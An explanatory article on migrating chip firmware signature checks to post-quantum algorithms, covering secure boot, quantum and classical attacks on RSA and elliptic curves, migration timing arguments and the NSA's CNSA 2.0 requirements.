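# Post-quantum migration of long-lived firmware signing keys

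## How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at the lowest level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. Almost every electronic device has some. It runs before the operating system and determines what loads next, so whoever controls the firmware controls the machine. Manufacturers therefore sign it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public verification key can check. A valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code and that it came from the signer (NIST, 2018).

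Most chips accept RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could forge both. Post-quantum migration means replacing them with signatures that no known quantum algorithm breaks. This is mostly a software change on a web server, but part of a chip's checking code and the data it relies on are in silicon that nobody can alter after manufacture. The chip may then run for ten years or more.

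### One boot, step by step

In secure boot, a chip checks every piece of code before running it. The chain of checks begins with code in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the chip. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the documentation of an open-source security chip, the designers keep this ROM as simple as possible because nobody can update it. The chip also has fuses, which are bits that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. The unchangeable code and data together form the root of trust, the starting point for every later check.

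Kelly, in *Hardware Secure Boot*, sets out the usual sequence for server components, in a specification that engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other firms wrote for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. The manufacturer prepares the chip once, by burning a hash of its verification key into the fuses. (A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and for a good one nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that gives the same string.) From then on the same thing happens at every start:

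1. The ROM copies the first stage of the firmware, and the verification key supplied with it, from flash storage into memory inside the chip. It copies both before it checks anything, so that an attacker cannot swap the contents of the flash between the check and the use.
2. The ROM hashes the supplied key and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the two differ, it rejects the image and looks for another boot source or starts a recovery routine.
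3. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the signature. It hashes the firmware and tests whether the signature fits that hash.
4. If the signature fits, the ROM passes control to the first stage, which can then check the next one.

Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot* describes the same order for the company's Arm-based processors, as does Espressif's *Introduction to Hardware Secure Boot* for microcontrollers in small connected devices. In Espressif's version, the chain runs from ROM to bootloader to application, and the running application checks any new version received over the air.

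Larger designs use the same principle with more layers. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Its fuses hold one 384-bit hash, which covers two lists of key hashes. The ROM checks the lists against the hash in the fuses, then checks the key in use against its listed hash. The signatures cover only a short header, which contains the hash of a table of contents. The table contains the hash of each piece of firmware, so a few slow signature checks are enough to authenticate all the firmware.

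### Two keys and a hash

The signing key never needs to be near the chip. Kelly's specification forbids a device from authenticating its boot code with a secret stored on the device, so an attacker who grinds a chip open and reads every fuse learns nothing that would help forge signatures with an ordinary computer. Manufacturers keep signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that holds the keys and signs with them. Kelly also recommends using the signing key that matches the fuses only to sign a list of further keys, which then sign the firmware. The HSM that holds the first key can then stay disconnected from the network, while another HSM serves the build systems daily.

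Designers fuse a hash of the verification key instead of the key itself mostly to save space. Espressif gives this reason, noting that the key contains a lot of data and there are few fuses. In Caliptra, an elliptic-curve verification key takes 96 bytes and a key for ML-DSA-87, one of the post-quantum schemes, takes 2,592, while the hash of either takes 48. Where keys are short enough, designers sometimes store them whole. The company zeroRISC explained in a 2024 post, *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, that OpenTitan does this with its elliptic-curve and hash-based verification keys, which it keeps in one-time memory, but that the larger lattice-based keys would not fit and would need to be stored as hashes.

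Storing only a hash of the verification key in a chip's fuses does not keep the key secret, because the ROM needs the full key to check a signature and has to get it from somewhere. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* describes a signature block at the end of every firmware image that contains the key. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* puts the key in the manifest of each boot image, and Caliptra puts it in an unsigned preamble. Anyone who downloads an update file, or buys one device and reads its flash memory, will usually have the key. A manufacturer can encrypt the firmware, but Kelly treats encryption as an optional extra that does not replace the signature. The scheme does not depend on hiding the verification key, and there is no reason to hide it from attackers who have only ordinary computers.

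### What a quantum computer could work out

An RSA verification key consists of an exponent $e$ and a large number $N$, which is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. The signing key is another exponent $d$, chosen so that $ed$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. To sign firmware whose padded hash is $h$, the HSM computes $s = h^d \bmod N$. The chip computes $s^e \bmod N$ and checks that the result equals $h$. Anyone who can factor $N$ into $p$ and $q$ can quickly calculate $d$, so the scheme's security depends on the fact that no ordinary computer can factor a 3,072-bit $N$.

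Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, factors $N$ by finding the length of a repeating cycle. If a number $a$ shares no factor with $N$, the remainders of $a, a^2, a^3, \ldots$ modulo $N$ eventually reach 1 and then repeat, in a cycle of length $r$. If $r$ is even, $N$ divides $(a^{r/2}-1)(a^{r/2}+1)$, and unless $N$ divides the second bracket by itself, each bracket shares a factor with $N$ other than 1 and $N$. For $N = 15$ and $a = 7$, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, so $r$ is 4 and $a^{r/2}$ is 49, which leaves remainder 4. With that remainder in place of 49, the brackets are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. If one choice of $a$ fails, another usually works.

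Every step uses school-level mathematics except finding $r$, the length of the cycle, which for a real key is far too long to step through. A quantum computer evaluates the powers on a superposition of a vast number of exponents. A Fourier transform then turns the repetition in those powers into a measurable fraction, and ordinary arithmetic recovers $r$ from that fraction.

A close variant of Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve signatures. The signing key is a number $d$, and the signer computes the verification key, a point $Q$, by adding a fixed point $G$ to itself $d$ times. The variant recovers $d$ from $Q$ and $G$. Longer keys do not help, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) states in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). In the textbook version of the algorithm, the work grows with roughly the cube of the key length, so doubling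 the length of an RSA key increases the attacker's work only about eightfold.

A machine that could do this to the keys in use is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). None exists yet, and the NSA notes that experts disagree widely about when one will. The owner of a CRQC could take the verification key from any firmware image, compute the signing key and sign any code. The HSM would not prevent this, since the attacker never touches it. The fuses would not prevent it either, because the forged image carries the manufacturer's genuine verification key and the hash therefore matches. The signature check would also pass, because the signature is mathematically correct.

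The hash itself is much more resistant to quantum attack. To pass the fuse check with their own key, an attacker would need one with the same hash as the manufacturer's key, and the only known way to find one, if the hash function is sound, is to try candidates. On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm reduces this search from $M$ tries to about $\sqrt{M}$. For a 384-bit hash, that means about $2^{192}$ steps instead of $2^{384}$. Espressif's fuses hold a 256-bit hash, which leaves about $2^{128}$ steps, and a machine doing a billion steps per second would need around $10^{22}$ years. Using a hundred machines would make the search only ten times faster. The zeroRISC post expresses doubt that Grover's algorithm weakens security much in practice.

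A different attack looks for a collision, which is any two inputs with the same hash. This is easier, taking about $2^{n/2}$ tries for an $n$-bit hash on an ordinary computer. In a public mailing list reply to Kobeissi (2025), *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Tommaso Gagliardoni wrote that another quantum algorithm lowers the exponent to $n/3$ in theory, and so suggested replacing SHA-256 with SHA-384. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, judge that the best known quantum attack is not significantly better than the ordinary one. The theoretical speed-up needs an enormous quantum memory, so the two views are closer than they sound. A collision is no use against a hash that is already in the fuses. It would help someone who could get the manufacturer to sign a harmless file with the same hash as a malicious one, which is a reason to prefer the longer hash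 when signing. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, do not expect NIST to have to abandon its existing hash functions.

### Later decryption and later forgery

The quantum threat to encrypted messages has already begun, because an adversary can record traffic today and read it once a CRQC exists. Moody and colleagues call this attack, usually known as "harvest now, decrypt later", one of the main reasons for urgency. In their account, an authentication system is secure as long as its algorithm is secure at the moment of the check. A quantum computer built later therefore cannot affect a signature check that a chip completed in 2025. According to the zeroRISC post, harvesting is no concern for secure boot, which involves no encryption.

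Collecting signed firmware now gives an attacker very little extra help later. It yields only the verification key, which the attacker could get just as easily on the day of the attack from any device still in service. The danger depends on how long chips go on accepting the old key. Yet Espressif (2026), describing a prototype with post-quantum boot checks, warns that adversaries can collect signed firmware now and return to it with stronger tools, and D'Onghia and Lioy similarly write of signatures that attackers harvest and break retroactively.

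That is also why ordinary authentication can wait and some firmware cannot. Moody and colleagues would let authentication systems keep RSA and elliptic curves until a capable quantum computer arrives, at which point operators have to switch them off. An operator can do that on a server. If the only signature check in a chip's ROM is an RSA check, there is nothing to switch to. For devices whose checking code nobody can update, they therefore want manufacturers to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start, if the device might still be in use when a CRQC appears. (Their report dates from November 2024, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list still showed it as a draft in the summer of 2026.)

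Kobeissi's slides originally treated broken signatures as a recoverable disaster. Ivan Mclean objected on the mailing list that almost every commercial device boots from ROM, with keys in ROM or fuses, so a software update can't repair the boot check if its signature scheme is broken. He was concerned about chips that cost about 20 dollars but sit inside aircraft, satellites and weapons worth millions. Kobeissi agreed and revised the slides. Mike Ounsworth proposed calling the problem "trust now, forge later".

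Uri Blumenthal was less convinced. He accepted that firmware was probably an exception to the rule that forging old signatures is pointless, but found it hard to picture someone installing firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a computer in 2035. Ounsworth answered with the examples of a passport valid for ten years, customers' satellites in orbit and HSMs replaced every ten years. Ounsworth's argument is stronger for long-lived equipment, though Blumenthal's doubt does fit a laptop that its owner will scrap in five years. The attacker also has to get the image onto the device, through physical access or the update channel, a practical limit that neither of them dwelt on. The update channel is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the signature is often what protects it. Espressif's chips, for example, check over-the-air updates by signature, and a quantum computer that could forge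 the signature could also break a network connection secured with RSA or elliptic curves.

Once attackers can forge the manufacturer's signatures, the manufacturer can still sign and ship new firmware, but the chip will also accept the attackers' firmware unless its designers provided a replacement key and a second algorithm in advance.

### The three kinds of replacement

In a post-quantum boot, the ROM still compares a key with the fuses and checks a signature, but it needs different code to do the checking. That code has to be in the chip before it leaves the factory. Moody and colleagues list three kinds of signature that could replace the current ones.

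LMS and XMSS use only hash functions. They sign with one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only once, so the signer must keep a record, called the state, of which keys it has used. SLH-DSA also uses only hash functions and needs no state, but its signatures are large, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes. ML-DSA needs no state either, and its signatures are 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers have studied this mathematics for less time than they have studied hash functions.

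## The argument for replacing fused keys early

Because the code for a quantum-resistant check has to be in the chip before it leaves the factory, manufacturers must choose it years before anyone knows whether the chip will need it. The case for choosing it now has four steps:

1. Some chips now in design will still be in use when someone has a CRQC.
2. Nobody can change the first signature check in these chips after manufacture.
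3. The owner of the CRQC could then forge signatures that the check accepts.
4. So the quantum-resistant check has to be in the design before tape-out, the point at which the designers send the finished layout to the factory.

The third step follows from Shor's algorithm, provided that the chip accepts RSA or elliptic-curve signatures on their own. The second step has support from the NSA, which warned on 2 December 2026 that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and that buyers who ignore this may have to replace the hardware. Some designs allow a later change, but only because someone planned for it before tape-out. Most of the uncertainty is in the first step.

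### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave the usual rule for deciding when to migrate. Let $x$ be the number of years that data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years that migration will take, and $z$ the number of years until a CRQC exists. There is a problem if

$$x + y > z.$$

The last message under the old system is sent $y$ years from now and must stay secret for $x$ years after that, so it is safe only if a CRQC arrives more than $x + y$ years from now.

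For signatures, the chip's service life takes the place of the secrecy period. Let $d$ be the time from the design freeze to shipment and $s$ the service life, and count $z$ from the freeze. The chip is exposed if

$$d + s > z,$$

and the exposure lasts $d + s - z$ years. An organisation migrating its servers can work faster and shorten $y$. A chip manufacturer has no such option after the freeze, short of recalling the chips.

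Suppose a manufacturer freezes a design in 2027, ships it in 2029 and expects customers to retire it in 2040. Then $d$ is 2, $s$ is 11, and the chip is exposed if a CRQC exists within 13 years of the freeze. If one appears in 2035, attackers have five years to use forged firmware. These dates are for the first chips sold. If the manufacturer sells the design until 2032 and customers keep each chip for 11 years, customers retire the last ones in 2043. If the manufacturer waits for the next generation to replace the old check, and that generation ships in 2031, every chip sold between 2029 and 2031 keeps the old check until 2040 or later.

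### How large a machine the attack needs

Nobody can measure $z$, but physicists can calculate how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a given key. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The main difficulty is that qubits make errors. These calculations usually assume that a physical qubit fails once in a thousand operations, but the attack takes billions. Error-correcting codes address this by spreading each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds of physical ones.

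*Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simplified example in which factoring an $N$-bit number takes about $2N$ logical qubits and $4N^3$ gates (elementary operations). For RSA-2048, that is 4,096 logical qubits and 34 billion gates. Keeping errors rare enough over that many gates takes 729 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 3 million physical qubits in total. The example leaves out the running time, and more careful designs need far fewer qubits.

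For several years the standard reference was Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), which put the figure at 20 million physical qubits. It assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with one error per thousand gates, one microsecond per round of error correction, and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut the number of qubits about twentyfold. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, better error correction and a better algorithm contributed equally to the reduction. The new algorithm computes the powers in Shor's method only approximately. It needs 1,399 logical qubits, compared with roughly 6,190 in the 2019 design. But it uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the operations that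 take most of the resources in such a run, up from about 2.6 billion.

The smaller machine is also slower. Notebookcheck puts the running time at about seven days of continuous operation, up from eight hours. A machine with a twentieth of the qubits therefore runs for about twenty times as long, and the number of qubit-hours hardly changes. The longer running time might rule out an attack on a payment that clears in minutes, but it makes almost no difference to a fused verification key, which stays the same for ten years. A forger could wait a week or even a year, so for firmware the size of the smallest machine that can finish the attack matters more than its speed.

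Gidney's figures also confirm that a longer RSA key helps little, because breaking RSA-4096 takes about twice as many logical qubits as breaking RSA-2048 and six times as many Toffoli gates.

Elliptic curves are easier to break than RSA-2048. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit curve. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that the attack takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about a seventieth of Gidney's gate count for RSA-2048. The researchers withheld their circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm the circuits' properties without seeing them. In June 2026, an independent group published a construction that needs similar resources for the main step.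 If researchers have begun to withhold their best circuits, published estimates may start to lag behind what some people know.

Other groups have also changed the hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses movable atoms, which let distant qubits interact and make denser error-correcting codes practical. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting circuits that inherently suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

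| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about a week |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |

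This literature also covers slow machines. The cat-qubit paper cites a 2026 calculation that a machine with 20,000 trapped ions would take 26 days to break a key on a 256-bit elliptic curve.

### From an estimate to a machine

Google's history of estimates for breaking RSA-2048 lists a billion physical qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* adds estimates of a million in 2025, 100,000 by February 2026 and then 10,000. From 2019 to 2025, the methods improved while the hardware assumptions stayed fixed. The last two reductions are less impressive than they look because they also depend on different hardware, which nobody has shown to work at this scale.

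The estimates are for computers that nobody has built. Such a computer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of qubits that all meet the assumed error rate at once, and it would have to run for days while ordinary electronics detect and correct errors as fast as they occur. In 2025 Google put existing machines at 100 to 1,000 qubits, and its estimates assumed a slightly better error rate than its own hardware achieved. Gidney's design would need about a thousand times as many qubits as the largest of those machines. The atomic design would need only about ten times as many, but the demands on each one would be much greater.

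Estimates of when a quantum computer could break these keys are harder to find than estimates of how many qubits it would need, and the NSA has not given a date. IBM announced in June 2025 that it planned a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029 and one with 2,000, able to run a billion gates, for 2033 or later. On paper, the second is roughly large enough to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. Government deadlines fall in the same period, though they are planning dates, not forecasts. The final version of NIST's transition report, which Moody and colleagues completed in October 2026, disallows RSA and elliptic curves after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

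For the chip that retires in 2040, the first step of the argument fails only if nobody builds a CRQC in the next fourteen years. IBM's larger machine could be six years late and still arrive before the chip retires. Company roadmaps are weak evidence, and the engineering may be much harder than the builders expect. Still, designing a chip on the assumption that every builder will fail for that long would take a lot of confidence.

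### Attacks without a quantum computer

A practical classical attack, one that uses ordinary computers, would have the same effect on a fused key as a CRQC, so $z$ is the time until the first practical attack of either kind. Classical attacks made unusual progress in 2026.

In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computation (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reports that the previous record had stood for only 16 days, but judges RSA-2048 still out of reach of classical computers. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the fastest known classical method, a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor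 as an 896-bit one, which supports that judgment. A 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard, which suggests something like a thousand GPU-years.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with less computation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* ("Four billion requests for one forgery") that a forgery takes four billion requests and that the agents cut the required computation by a factor of 3.5. An HSM that signs a few firmware releases a month would never answer that many requests. Factoring is the greater danger to firmware, because the attacker needs only the verification key. Most software moved to longer keys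 years ago, but a chip with a 1,024-bit check in its ROM cannot be updated to use them.

Elliptic-curve keys may have aged much faster. On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office and two US security agencies announced in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST had not named them by 4 December either.

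Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's accompanying advice that someone has found a classical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The NSA told organisations to look for uses of elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but it did not flag RSA and even tolerates RSA-2048 in older systems. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds this reading plausible but offers a more mundane one. The NSA may know of no software that supports the 256-bit curve P-256 but not P-384, in which case it had no reason to exempt P-256.

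Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on a rumour that the security of an $N$-bit curve has dropped from $N/2$ bits to $N/3$. A 256-bit key would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, while a 384-bit key would still offer 128. Each bit of security doubles the attacker's work. Cook estimates that breaking one 256-bit key would cost around $100 million, give or take a factor of ten. Nobody has published such an attack, and experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Valsorda's inference fits the pattern of the NSA's advice well but remains unconfirmed.

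If it is right, browsers and servers can move to larger curves or to RSA while they prepare for post-quantum signatures, but much hardware cannot. According to Garrett, most TPMs (security chips that hold a computer's keys) more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Valsorda adds that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable starting point remains. Adding a post-quantum check to a boot ROM therefore achieves nothing if the chip still accepts the old signature on its own.

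### Objections

Many chips will go out of service long before 2040. If customers keep the example chip for only five years, the first ones will go out of service in 2034, and few of them will still be in use if a CRQC appears in 2035. A manufacturer of a cheap consumer product could reasonably wait a generation. But designers rarely decide how long a chip stays in use. Owners resell equipment, keep spares and run old machines for as long as they work, so the average service life understates how long the last chips will need protection.

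A forger also has to deliver the firmware, which requires physical access if the device takes no updates over a network. An attacker with physical access may have cheaper options than forgery. For TPMs, Garrett estimates that extracting a key from the chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker who can do that has no reason to spend more on breaking the cryptography. Firmware differs because a physical attack opens one chip at a time, whereas a recovered signing key works on every chip that trusts it, so an attacker could spread Cook's $100 million over the whole fleet.

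The date of a practical attack is uncertain, and a manufacturer could spend money on a check that never matters. Comparing the cost of an unneeded check with the loss from a missing one is a better guide than a best guess at the year. If $p$ is the chance of a practical attack before the chip retires, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of the new check, the check is worth adding when $c < pL$. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of an attack before 2040 should still add the check if it costs less than a tenth of the loss. Adding it takes some engineering work and ROM space and slows the boot, while the loss could include replacing every chip in the field. For a two-dollar part in a toy, the check may well not be worth adding.

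The objection with the most recent evidence is that replacing keys early could lock in the wrong algorithm. Newer algorithms have had less scrutiny, and a signature check fixed in hardware can't be changed if its algorithm proves weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's competition for additional signature schemes, that halves its effective key size and so reduces the attacker's work to about its square root. A manufacturer that had already put HAWK into silicon would be left with the weakened scheme in those chips.

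On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, the kind of structured lattice behind ML-DSA. Its running time grows roughly as $n^{\log n}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured block in the lattice. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack to grow much faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break the standard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results two weeks early, worked out why the practical effect is so small. ML-DSA keeps $n$ fixed at 256 and reaches higher security by using more blocks, so the slow growth in $n$ gives an attacker little help. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack's cost against the smallest version of ML-DSA at far more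 than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. By comparison, the best attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about $2^{26}$ Toffoli gates.

CIRG expects the new attack to improve. It advises organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly. A scheme fixed in ROM can't be replaced quickly unless the designers build in an alternative. But that objection also applies to leaving RSA or elliptic curves in ROM, and both have a known quantum attack. A manufacturer worried about lattices can choose a hash-based signature check for the root of trust. The scheme is secure as long as its hash function is, and the fuse check already relies on a hash function.

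## What CNSA 2.0 requires and when

The NSA also recommends hash-based signature checks for firmware, and buyers that own National Security Systems have to follow its rules. The NSA (2022) describes these systems as networks that contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work. In *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, a presentation on behalf of the agency, Stern (2026) counts most Defense Department and intelligence agency systems among them, including GPS and weapon systems. The rules are based on the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of quantum-resistant algorithms.

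### Where the obligation comes from

The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2022) only gave notice of future requirements. The obligation comes from CNSSP 15, a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems, the government body that sets security policy for national security systems. The committee updated CNSSP 15 to require CNSA 2.0 and to set dates. Under another of its policies, CNSSP 11, owners of these systems must buy commercial security products that meet the requirements of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which evaluates products against published documents called Protection Profiles. According to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a presidential memorandum of 12 June 2026 let the committee issue binding directives to every federal agency that runs a national security system, including civilian agencies.

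Outsiders had trouble finding the updated policy, CNSSP 15. Stern (2025) announced new guidance on a public mailing list in *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ*. John Mattsson of Ericsson had found only the 2016 version of CNSSP 15 on the committee's website, so he asked the list for the updated one. Another reader asked again about a week later, but nobody on the list supplied a copy. That left manufacturers to work from the NSA's FAQ, whose version 2.1 dates from December 2024.

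The FAQ is for both vendors and owners of National Security Systems, but only the owners have to comply. Vendors who want to sell to those owners need it to know what to build. The NSA says it is not dictating algorithms to anyone outside National Security Systems. A manufacturer can therefore make a chip that checks only RSA signatures, although a government owner who buys it may be breaking the rules.

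### The dates

The NSA has published one timetable by type of product and another that covers everything. In the April 2024 version of its FAQ, the NSA wanted firmware signing to start moving to CNSA 2.0 immediately, to "support and prefer" it by 2025 "where available", and to "exclusively use" it by 2030. Traditional networking equipment also had until 2030, while browsers, cloud services and operating systems had until 2033.

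Version 2.1 drops that list and gives general dates, which apply "unless otherwise noted". In March 2026 Stern still described them as a default that separate guidance for a product type could override. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* treats the firmware date as still in force and takes it to mean the end of 2030. If that is right, firmware has a year less than the default. Either way, owners have until the end of 2030 to phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0, so the difference hardly matters for a chip whose boot check nobody can change.

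| Date | Rule for National Security Systems |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Firmware signing supports and prefers CNSA 2.0, where available |
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions comply with CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2028 | NIAP accepts only compliant products for evaluation |
| 2030 | Firmware signing uses CNSA 2.0 exclusively |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners have phased out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 |
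| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 is mandatory in use |

"Support and prefer" makes sense for network connections, because two servers that support a new algorithm can agree to use it and still fall back on the old one when they meet an older machine. A boot ROM instead checks whatever signature comes with the image, so a forger will supply the old kind. The preference period helps get the new check into silicon, but it does not protect a chip that still accepts the old signature alone.

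The acquisition date is also less strict than it looks, because NIAP's dates are later. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing laboratory atsec, NIAP will still accept products throughout 2027 that meet only CNSA 1.0, the previous algorithm list, which allows RSA and elliptic curves. It can add those products to its approved list until the end of 2028. From 1 January 2028, every cryptographic function in a newly submitted product must comply with CNSA 2.0.

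atsec presents this as two years early, since it had expected the requirement in 2030, but it is a year later than the NSA's date for acquisitions. The words "unless otherwise noted" probably cover the gap. Version 2.1 also lets systems that NIAP had already validated stay approved for the life of that validation. Some equipment that owners buy in 2027 or 2028 may therefore still have an RSA or elliptic-curve root of trust, although NIAP will give compliant products priority in the queue.

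### The approved signatures

CNSA 2.0 contains three signature algorithms that a manufacturer can use for firmware:

| Algorithm | Approved use | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LMS | Firmware and software | All in NIST's standard SP 800-208; the NSA recommends SHA-256/192 |
| XMSS | Firmware and software | All in SP 800-208 |
| ML-DSA | Any signature | ML-DSA-87 only |

SHA-256/192 is SHA-256 with its output cut to 192 bits, which makes the signatures shorter. CNSA 2.0 allows only SHA-384 and SHA-512 for ordinary hashing, but the NSA accepts a shorter hash where it is part of an approved algorithm. Grover's algorithm would need about $2^{96}$ steps to find an input that matches a given 192-bit hash, or about 2.5 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

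The NSA excludes several schemes that NIST has standardised. It does not allow the multi-tree schemes HSS and XMSS^MT, in which one hash tree signs the roots of others. Excluding them makes backups harder. It also does not allow SLH-DSA, a choice that some cryptographers dispute. The NSA does not expect to add FN-DSA, another lattice scheme that NIST has selected, because implementation errors seem more likely to weaken it.

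CNSA 2.0 also rules out HashML-DSA, a variant of ML-DSA that hashes the message before signing. This matters to firmware teams, who would often rather send an HSM a short hash than a whole image. On the mailing list, Markku-Juhani Saarinen read the standard as making HashML-DSA the only compliant way to combine SHA-384 with ML-DSA. Uri Blumenthal answered that ML-DSA can sign any message, so a signer can hash the firmware with SHA-512 and sign the result as an ordinary message. The FAQ supports Blumenthal, since it refers to combining the approved hash functions "in a standard way with ML-DSA-87", but it doesn't specify how.

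The hash rules also affect the key hashes that chips store in fuses. For integrity checks inside hardware, such as those at boot, the NSA allows SHA3-384 and SHA3-512 as well as the general-purpose SHA-384 and SHA-512. On a plain reading, chips that check their verification key against a 256-bit hash, as Espressif's do, would not comply, while Caliptra's 384-bit hash is long enough. Graham Costa of Thales asked whether a vendor could also use SHA-3 in a firmware update mechanism, but Stern did not answer on the list.

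Designers who build an algorithm into ROM need the CNSA 2.0 algorithm list to stay the same, and so far it has. Encryption Consulting, a vendor, mentions an update in May 2025, but the algorithms Stern presented in March 2026 match those of December 2024. Stern expected no major revisions during the transition.

### Why the NSA treats firmware separately

The NSA gives three reasons for listing LMS and XMSS separately for firmware and software:

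- NIST standardised them earlier and already had tests for them, while other quantum-resistant signatures were harder to obtain.
- Firmware is more urgent, because many devices cannot easily change their checking algorithm. Even in a flexible design, the root of trust may need to be quantum-resistant years before the rest of the system.
- Hash-based signatures have a long history of cryptanalysis, and their drawbacks matter little in this use. Keeping track of used keys suits a signer who issues firmware releases.

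Availability is now a weaker reason to choose LMS or XMSS, because NIST published the final ML-DSA standard in August 2024 and version 2.1 of the FAQ approves validated ML-DSA for firmware. The FAQ suggests ML-DSA for signers who need more signatures than one LMS or XMSS key can reasonably supply, or whose signing system spans several locations. The NSA still wanted manufacturers to begin with LMS or XMSS instead of waiting, because a small component can take years to reach a finished product.

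Anthropic's published lattice attack does not break ML-DSA, but it slightly strengthens the cryptanalytic argument for hash-based signatures. Where both ML-DSA and hash-based signatures are practical, that argument is now a better reason to choose LMS or XMSS than the date of the standard.

### Testing the chip and testing the signer

NIST runs two validation programmes. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) tests whether an implementation of an algorithm gives the right results. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) examines a complete module, including how it protects its keys.

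A product that only verifies signatures needs to pass only the algorithm tests. Only the signer has to keep state, so a chip that never signs cannot reuse a one-time key. A signer that is itself a National Security System must use CMVP-validated hardware or follow other NSA guidance. The NSA will not waive this requirement, even for an organisation whose HSM lacks validation.

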